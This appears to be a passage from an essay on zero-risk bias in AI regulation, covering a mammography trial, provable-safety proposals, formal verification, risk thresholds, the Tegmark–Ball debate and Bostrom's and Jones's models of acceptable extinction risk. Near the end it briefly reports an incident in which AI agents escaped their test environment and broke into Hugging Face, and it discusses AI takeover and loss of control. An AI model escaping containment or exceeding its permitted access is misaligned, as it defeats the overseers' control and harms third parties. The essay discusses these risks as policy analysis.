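A zero-risk rule could leave people worse off. For example, a rule that no AI system may miss a cancer would keep breast screening without AI, which missed more cancers in a trial that randomly assigned about 106,000 Swedish women to screening with or without AI. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers et al., 2026) reports that radiologists using AI detected 80.5 percent of cancers at screening, compared with 73.8 percent for two radiologists working without it. At those rates, screening would miss 195 of every 1,000 cancers with AI and 262 without it.

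AI does not seem to have caused more false alarms. *Augmentation or erosion*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, reports an interim analysis of the first 80,033 women in which the false-positive rate was 1.5 percent in both groups.

The comparison per 1,000 cancers makes AI look somewhat better than it is. The trial counted a cancer as missed if it was diagnosed between screenings. These cancers were only 12 percent less common in the AI group, and the difference was not statistically significant. Together with the detection rates, this implies that screening with AI found about 29 percent more cancers. Most of the improvement therefore came from finding additional cancers at screening, some of which might never have caused harm, rather than from preventing later diagnoses. But the argument against the no-misses rule holds even if AI is only no worse than the existing method.

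The rule is hypothetical, and a more sensible one would require evidence that the new method misses no more cancers than the old one. *Diagnostic accuracy, fairness and clinical implementation of AI for breast cancer screening* shows why such evidence is still worth collecting. In a retrospective test on 115,973 mammograms, Google's system detected a larger share of cancers than the first radiologist to read the scans. When researchers ran it at 12 sites without letting it affect patients' care, the new data differed enough from the old that they had to recalibrate its threshold. In cases like this, checking that the technology is safe and making it useful involve much the same work. This is consistent with *Beyond the False Dichotomy* (Herbosch, 2026), which argues that the choice between AI safety and innovation is a false one.

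### What a proof of safety would guarantee

Provable safety is the most ambitious form of guarantee. Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues (2024) argue in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* that testing cannot provide enough confidence in very capable systems, because testers may miss a serious flaw. They say developers of systems above some level of risk or capability should have to demonstrate safety with a quantitative guarantee.

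Such a guarantee needs a world model, which is a mathematical description of how the system's outputs affect the world, and a safety specification, which defines acceptable effects. A program called a verifier then checks whether the system meets the specification according to the world model. One of the paper's examples is an AI system that screens orders for synthetic DNA. The specification requires it to reject sequences that someone could use to make a pathogen, and the world model describes how molecular structure relates to disease. The verifier checks that the risk from each accepted sequence is below a fixed limit.

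A safety guarantee holds only relative to the world model and the specification. If the world model omits the fact that two harmless genetic sequences can be combined into a dangerous one, the system can still help someone make a pathogen even if every step of the proof is correct.

Critics can object that the world is too complex to model accurately enough. Dalrymple and colleagues reply that the model can include its own uncertainty. If the chance that the model is wrong is at most ε at each step, a system that provably meets its specification for n steps will meet it in the real world with a probability of at least (1 − ε)^n. This guarantee weakens quickly as the system runs for longer. With a 1 in 10,000 chance of error per step, the minimum probability is about 90 percent after 1,000 steps but only 37 percent after 10,000. The actual probability may be higher, since a wrong model doesn't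 always lead to harm. Dalrymple and colleagues suggest approving systems for limited periods, after which they must pass verification again or shut down safely.

Two other replies from proponents of guaranteed safety are less convincing. They argue that if an AI system can plan reliably enough to threaten humanity, then sufficiently accurate world models must be possible. But causing harm may take much less knowledge than ruling it out, just as a burglar needs to find only one unlocked window while the owner has to check them all. They also point out that every approach to safety relies on assumptions about the world, and that a world model at least makes them explicit. Making assumptions explicit is useful, but it doesn't show that anyone can make them accurate enough to support a guarantee.

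Specifying harm may be harder still. Dalrymple and colleagues admit that "harm" is vague, and that whether a chatbot's advice is harmful can depend on many facts about the world. A simpler measure may stop tracking harm once a capable system optimises for it. They suggest starting with narrower properties, such as that nobody can log into a computer without the right credentials. They also think AI could help people write and criticise specifications.

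Aviation history suggests that a wrong specification is a serious danger. In *Where AI Assurance Might Go Wrong*, Bloomfield and Rushby (2024) report that the failures came from the safety requirements themselves, and that no modern aircraft accident has resulted from a failure to verify that the system met them. The designers of the Boeing 737 MAX, for example, had not dealt with the danger of a single faulty sensor before the fatal crashes. Bloomfield and Rushby count eight steps in engineering a safety-critical system and say that Guaranteed Safe AI explicitly covers only three, leaving out the analysis of hazards and the check that the requirements address them. They aren't asking for lower standards, since they believe critical systems need far more confidence than everyday ones.

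Dalrymple and colleagues accept an upper limit on the probability of harm as a guarantee, and want society to decide what level of risk is acceptable. Their proposal for provable safety is therefore not a zero-risk demand, and the critics' argument against insisting on zero does not apply to it. The critics' argument about delay does apply if the necessary models and specifications take decades to build. Many advocates of strict AI rules don't ask for mathematical proof.

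### Cheaper proofs

Formal verification, which means proving mathematically that software has a stated property, has become much less expensive. It used to take so much expert labour that few projects could afford it. Verifying seL4, the core of an operating system, took 20 person-years. Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) reports that its model Claude proved security properties for 123 open-source libraries in a project with the company Theorem. The proofs run to 180 million lines (Smith, *Claude Writes 180 Million Lines of Proofs*, 2026). That is too much for anyone to read, but a much smaller program can check them.

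Once a developer has a suitable specification and a working method of proof, verifying the next system can cost much less than verifying the first. This weakens the claim that each further reduction in risk must cost more, at least for ordinary software.

The proofs are narrow. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026) reports that they cover 239 small test programs built from the libraries, for inputs under 64 megabytes. They show that these programs finish without crashing or making a memory error on a mathematical model of a RISC-V processor running Linux. RISC-V is less widely used than x86, the design found in most PCs and servers, but that limit may not last. A week later, Leip's *Announcing Zellic's and V12's Work on x86 Binary Formal Verification* (2026) reported a proof covering the complete run of an x86 program.

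Other gaps will be harder to close. A library that decompresses images could return the wrong picture every time and still satisfy a proof that it never crashes. Real hardware can also behave differently from the model used in the proof, and attackers have broken into formally verified systems by exploiting the physical properties of the chips. Tolmach and Klaus (2026) say in *The proof is in the spec* that as proofs become easier to produce, the difficult part becomes choosing the specification and the assumptions. They have an interest in this claim because their employer sells verification, but the aircraft record supports them.

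The 123 libraries are also conventional software, and "does not crash" has an exact meaning. A proof that a general-purpose AI system will not cause serious harm would need a definition of harm and a model of how people respond to what the system does, and making proofs easier to produce does not provide either.

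## The case for very strict standards when harm could be catastrophic and irreversible

Some of the most prominent advocates of stopping AI development reject the idea of waiting for a proof of safety. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares call for a worldwide ban on advanced AI in their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025). On the book's website, they answer "No" to the question *Are you saying we need provably safe AI?* They say such a proof is probably impossible and probably wouldn't be worth it even if it were possible, and they approve of society taking justified risks. They want a ban because they believe superintelligence, meaning AI that far outperforms people at almost everything, would kill everyone if developers built it with anything like present knowledge. Someone who accepts that estimate doesn't need an unusually strict standard to support a ban, since almost any standard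 would forbid a technology that dangerous.

The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit, published its *Statement on Superintelligence* in October 2025. The statement, which has 71,390 signatures, calls for a ban on developing superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that the work will be safe and the result controllable, and until the public strongly supports it. It doesn't specify an acceptable level of risk. Zvi Mowshowitz, a blogger who signed it, writes in *New Statement Calls For Not Building Superintelligence For Now* that the risk should be very low but need not be zero, and that nobody can ever prove a superintelligence safe. The condition about public support is not really a safety standard, because people might not want superintelligence even if it were safe.

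Other proposals would set numerical limits on risk. *Affirmative safety* (2024) proposes that regulators choose a risk threshold for each kind of large-scale harm and require developers to present evidence that they stay below it. The example thresholds are 1 in 100,000 for AI systems escaping human control and for AI-enabled biological weapons, and 1 in 1,000 for an unexpected economic shock. These figures are only illustrations, and they leave open whether the limit applies per year, per company or per model. A limit of 1 in 100,000 per year would allow a 0.1 percent chance of catastrophe over a century. If the limit applied to each model and companies released 100 models a year, the chance over the same century could be almost 10 percent.

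Regulators already use risk thresholds in other industries. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung, 2024) cites a US aviation rule under which failures that prevent a safe landing should happen no more than once in a billion flight-hours. British nuclear regulators consider a risk to a member of the public unacceptable above a 1 in 10,000 chance of death per plant per year, and broadly acceptable below 1 in a million. The paper argues that AI companies should set risk thresholds too, but not rely on them alone, because estimates of AI risk are still very unreliable and a strict limit would tempt companies to produce low ones. It recommends using risk thresholds to help set capability thresholds, which are easier to test and specify what a model must be able to do before it needs more safeguards.

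Roman Yampolskiy, a computer scientist at the University of Louisville, demands something close to a guarantee. He writes in *On the Controllability of Artificial Intelligence* that AI must be 100 percent safe where human existence is at stake. Hunt and Yampolskiy (2023), in *Building Superintelligence Is Riskier Than Russian Roulette*, call it unacceptable to have "only probabilistic confidence" that people can control a superintelligent system. In an interview on the podcast The Great Simplification (2026), Yampolskiy compares the search for control to the search for perpetual motion, saying that developers would need a "perpetual safety machine" that never made a mistake, however capable it became and whoever attacked it. He wants a permanent ban on general superintelligence but supports narrow systems, such as one that only predicts how proteins fold.

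This is a zero-risk demand, limited to one technology. But Yampolskiy also believes that control is impossible, which is what he means when he puts the chance of extinction at 99 percent. He would therefore reach the same conclusion with a much looser standard. His demand for perfection would make a difference only if someone found a way to make the risk small, and the demand would then be hard to defend. Nobody can guarantee that a permanent ban would work either, because it would have to hold against every company and government that wanted to break it.

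### The Tegmark–Ball debate

Max Tegmark, an MIT professor who co-founded the Future of Life Institute, defended the statement in a debate with Dean Ball, a former White House adviser who helped write the Trump administration's AI Action Plan. Liron Shapira hosted the debate on his podcast (*Max Tegmark vs. Dean Ball*, 2025).

Ball objected that regulators don't usually ask anyone to prove a negative. An aircraft manufacturer has to prove that its parts meet particular standards, such as the right alloy in a turbine blade, not that a plane will never crash. He doubted that anyone could write such standards for a system that can do almost anything. A law might define superintelligence so broadly that it banned useful systems, or give a regulator so much discretion that industries threatened by AI could use it to protect themselves. Ball also argued that researchers can't find out whether superintelligence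 is safe without building large parts of it, so a ban would give that work to a government-approved monopoly.

Tegmark replied that the law needn't define superintelligence. Developers would give independent experts a quantitative case that the benefits outweigh the harms, as drug companies do. The experts would reject a powerful system if its developer couldn't show that people would stay in control of it. He compared this with nuclear power, where a company can't start building a reactor until it has calculated that the reactor will melt down less than once in 10,000 years.

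He also cited thalidomide, a drug for morning sickness that caused severe birth defects. He said it had harmed more than 100,000 American babies, but the usual estimate is around 10,000 worldwide. Very few were American because the Food and Drug Administration had refused to approve the drug without better evidence of safety, which supports his argument better than his own version of the story does.

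The comparison with other industries is a good argument that developers should supply the evidence, but it doesn't show that they can. Reactor engineers can estimate the risk of a meltdown partly from records of how often pumps and valves fail, but nobody has comparable records for losing control of a superintelligence.

Ball thought that supporters of pre-approval rules should bear the burden of proof, because such rules are costly and hard to change. His example was drug trials, which measure average results in large groups and so are poorly suited to treatments tailored to one patient. He preferred to let courts hold companies liable for harm and to develop standards from experience. But he conceded that liability works poorly for the worst outcomes, since no company could pay for a pandemic. Tegmark argued that learning from mistakes worked for fire and cars but fails when even one mistake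 would be unacceptable.

The two were closer on policy than they first appeared. Tegmark said he would be happy to start with a single requirement, a good quantitative case that a system won't overthrow the US government. Ball said he might support asking companies for guarantees about tests of their models. They disagreed much more about the risk without new regulation. Ball put the chance of AI taking over and killing large numbers of people at about 0.01 percent, while Tegmark put the chance of losing control at over 90 percent.

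Suppose these estimates applied to a single system. By the rule p > B / (A + B), Ball should block the system only if wrongly allowing it would be more than 9,999 times as bad as wrongly blocking it. Tegmark should block it unless wrongly blocking it would be at least nine times as bad as wrongly allowing it. Even Ball's estimate is ten times the example limit for loss of control in *Affirmative safety*.

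### A test for zero-risk bias

None of these positions is evidence of zero-risk bias, because none involves choosing between eliminating one risk and reducing the total by more. A test for the bias would resemble the 1993 landfill question. Suppose AI could cause a catastrophe by two routes, one with a probability of 8 percent and the other with 4 percent. One plan eliminates the smaller risk and cuts the larger to 7 percent. The other halves both, leaving a total of 6 percent.

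Preferring the first plan because it removes a risk completely is zero-risk bias, and it means accepting an extra percentage point of catastrophic risk. It is not zero-risk bias to call 6 percent far too high and want to wait until the total is below 0.01 percent. Yampolskiy would reject both plans, which is a demand for zero risk, but we can't infer from it which plan he considers better.

A badly designed threshold could produce a similar mistake even in people who don't have the bias. Suppose regulators set a limit of 1 in 100,000 for each kind of catastrophe, and a developer's risks are 1.1 in 100,000 for biological weapons and 0.9 in 100,000 for cyberattacks. The developer would have to cut the first by 0.1, even if the same money could cut the second by 0.5 and both catastrophes would be equally bad. A limit on the combined risk would avoid this.

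### Why a very low limit need not be zero

Humanity can't recover from extinction, so it has to avoid it every year. If the annual risk is 1 percent, the chance of surviving a century is 0.99 to the 100th power, or about 37 percent. An annual risk of 0.1 percent gives a 90 percent chance, and 0.01 percent gives 99 percent. An annual limit that looks extreme can therefore be reasonable over a century. But eliminating the last 0.01 percent would add only one percentage point to the chance of survival, far less than either of the earlier reductions. The shoppers in Greensboro, by contrast, paid more to eliminate the last of a risk than for the reduction before it.

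Sunstein rejects the strong precautionary principle but supports a narrower one for catastrophes. In *Irreversible and Catastrophic* (2006), he argues that regulators should consider the worst outcomes even when they are very unlikely, and should pay extra to avoid them, as people do when they buy insurance. When nobody can estimate the probabilities, he thinks it may make sense to compare worst cases, as the 2024 AEI post recommends. But he also wants regulators to count the costs and dangers of the precautions, which limits how much extra they should pay.

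The economists Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher showed in 1974 that even someone who is indifferent to risk can be justified in waiting when a decision is irreversible. They considered whether to develop a natural area that could still be built on later if it was preserved, but might never be restored once it was built on.

The same reasoning applies to releasing an AI system that nobody could recall. Suppose that releasing it is worth 10 if the system is safe and −100 if it isn't, and that there is a 5 percent chance it is unsafe. The expected value of releasing it now is 0.95 × 10 − 0.05 × 100 = 4.5, which looks worthwhile. If waiting a year would reduce the benefit to 9 but show whether the system was safe, the developer could release it only if it was, and the expected value would rise to 0.95 × 9 = 8.55. The argument supports a delay only if people learn enough from it, because if they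 learned nothing, releasing the system a year later would be worth 3.55, less than the 4.5 from releasing it now.

Nassim Taleb, a former trader who writes about risk, and his colleagues go further in *The Precautionary Principle* (2014), arguing that ordinary cost-benefit analysis fails when an activity could cause ruin, a loss from which there is no recovery. A gambler who stakes everything on every bet will almost certainly go broke eventually, however good the odds. Taleb and his colleagues would put the burden of proof on anyone whose activity could cause irreversible harm worldwide, but not where the harm would stay local, as with a single nuclear plant. They applied this rule to genetically modified crops, a case Castro and McLaughlin cite as an example of precaution leading to deaths.

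Repeated risks make ruin certain only if they don't shrink fast enough. If a technology carries a 1 percent risk of extinction in its first year and the risk halves every year after that, humanity has about a 98 percent chance of never being wiped out by it. The ruin argument is therefore a strong objection to taking a 1 percent risk every year, but a weaker one to taking it once.

### Tiny probabilities and disputed estimates

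If extinction is bad enough, even a tiny chance of it can outweigh everything else. The philosopher Nick Bostrom once calculated that reducing existential risk by a millionth of one percentage point is worth at least 100 million lives, assuming at least 10^16 future lives. The Swedish mathematician Olle Häggström, who is very worried about AI himself, recalls in *Full speed ahead!* that the thought of politicians taking this literally made him extremely uneasy. This reasoning could justify almost any restriction, as well as almost any gamble that someone thought might prevent extinction.

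Advocates of strict rules can avoid this problem by ignoring risks below some level, such as the 1 in a million that British nuclear regulators broadly accept, though any such level is partly arbitrary. They can also deny that the probability is tiny. Yudkowsky and Soares do this and reject the argument that even a small chance of extinction is worth preventing, so their case depends on whether their estimate is right.

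Doubt about the estimates doesn't justify ignoring the risk. Someone who thinks there is a 99 percent chance that Ball's estimate is right and a 1 percent chance that Tegmark's is should put the risk at about 0.9 percent, 90 times Ball's figure. But averaging like this gives a lot of influence to whoever offers the most extreme number, so the reasons behind each estimate matter.

Tegmark said that he and three students had calculated that a popular method for controlling superintelligence failed 92 percent of the time, even in the most optimistic scenario. That result is evidence about only one of the methods developers might use. Ball said that nobody had given a persuasive account of how extinction would happen, and that companies wouldn't release a model that seemed able to overthrow the government. His second claim assumes that companies would notice the danger in time, and Tegmark pointed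 out that the makers of thalidomide hadn't noticed the danger of their drug in time.

### The cost of waiting

Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, compares building superintelligence to risky surgery for a fatal condition, since about 170,000 people die every day without it. He assumes that people have an average of 40 years left to live, and that superintelligence could keep everyone as healthy as a 20-year-old, which would raise life expectancy to about 1,400 years. If launching it now has a probability x of killing everyone, the launch increases life expectancy when

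(1 − x) × 1,400 > 40,

which is true for any x below about 97 percent. If superintelligence added only 20 years, the limit would be 33 percent.

In Bostrom's model, waiting makes sense as long as safety research reduces the risk fast enough to make up for the people who die in the meantime. His basic formula implies launching when the chance of killing everyone is still about 19 percent if research cuts the risk by 10 percent a year, or about 3 percent if research halves it every year.

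These limits are high because Bostrom counts only people who are already alive. He acknowledges this, and adds in the online version that deciding on the best timing overall would require considering other important factors. Häggström objects that the paper leaves out future generations and doesn't mention consent. He thinks a solid majority of the world's population should agree before anyone takes such a risk, and that most people would find it absurd to accept even a 1 percent chance of extinction in order to live to 1,000. One commenter in the paper's online discussion defends its approach by arguing that governments give little weight to people who might live in future millennia. That describes governments fairly, but it doesn't justify giving those people no weight.

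The acceptable risk is much lower if the aim is to keep humanity alive. Delay then matters only because something else might destroy humanity first. Suppose the chance of that is 0.1 percent a year, and research again cuts the risk from AI by 10 percent a year. Waiting is worthwhile until the AI risk falls to about 1 percent. Below that, another year of research removes less risk than the delay adds. The limit is therefore about 1 percent instead of 19, but still not zero. In *A simple model of AGI deployment risk*, Binder (2021) was surprised by how easily a risk of a few percent could be a rational gamble.

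Tegmark and Yampolskiy also reply that narrow AI could provide many of the medical benefits without the danger. Bostrom accepts that longer delays would make sense if death rates fell before superintelligence arrived. But he doubts that death rates would fall quickly, because new treatments must go through long clinical trials.

In *The A.I. Dilemma* (2023), the economist Charles Jones asks how much risk of extinction people should accept in return for faster growth. His answer depends heavily on γ, which measures how quickly extra consumption loses its value as people get richer. When γ is 1, doubling someone's consumption adds the same amount to their wellbeing whether they are rich or poor. When γ is 2 or 3, the benefit shrinks so quickly that even infinite wealth adds only a limited amount. The table shows the highest one-time risk of extinction worth accepting in Jones's model to raise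 growth above 2 percent a year.

| γ | 10 percent growth | Infinite consumption | 10 percent growth and lifespans doubled to 200 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.01 | 35.0% | 93.4% | 57.2% |
| 2 | 4.9% | 7.1% | 29.0% |
| 3 | 1.9% | 2.6% | 26.5% |

With γ at 2 or 3, the highest acceptable extinction risk in Jones's model is only a few percent if AI just makes people richer. It rises above 25 percent if AI also doubles lifespans, because extra years of life don't lose their value as extra consumption does. Jones points out that his model treats a 10 percent chance of extinction as no worse than the certain death of 10 percent of the population. Many people think extinction would be worse, and counting it as worse would lower the acceptable risk in both cases.

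In Jones's model, the acceptable risk falls to zero when AI brings only wealth and the distant future counts as much as the present, because no gain is then worth any chance of losing an infinite future. Someone could therefore demand zero risk without any psychological bias. But if AI also extends lives, giving more weight to the future has the opposite effect, and in Jones's example the acceptable risk rises above 90 percent. The result depends too much on the model's assumptions to be a sound basis for a law.

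A delay could also fail to reduce the risk. Bostrom warns that a ban could push research into the military or into less cooperative countries, require oppressive enforcement, or become permanent. If computing power kept growing during a pause, progress could be dangerously sudden afterwards. *The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* (2023) discusses an economic model by Leopold Aschenbrenner, which suggests that faster growth can sometimes make humanity safer overall. Richer societies spend more on safety, so growth can shorten the period when they can destroy themselves but are not yet willing to pay for enough protection.

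Bostrom would prefer developers to move quickly until they can build superintelligence, then pause for months or a few years before deploying it fully. Researchers could use the pause to study the system itself, which would address Ball's objection that nobody can test a system before it exists. But the plan depends on containing the system during that study. Yampolskiy warns that a system may already be dangerous during testing, and he cites a 2026 incident in which OpenAI's agents escaped their test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models.

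Governments could also reduce the risk by spending more on safety, with or without a pause. *Some economics of artificial superintelligence* (2025) cites a later estimate by Jones that it would be worth spending at least 1 percent of GDP a year to avert catastrophic risk from AI.
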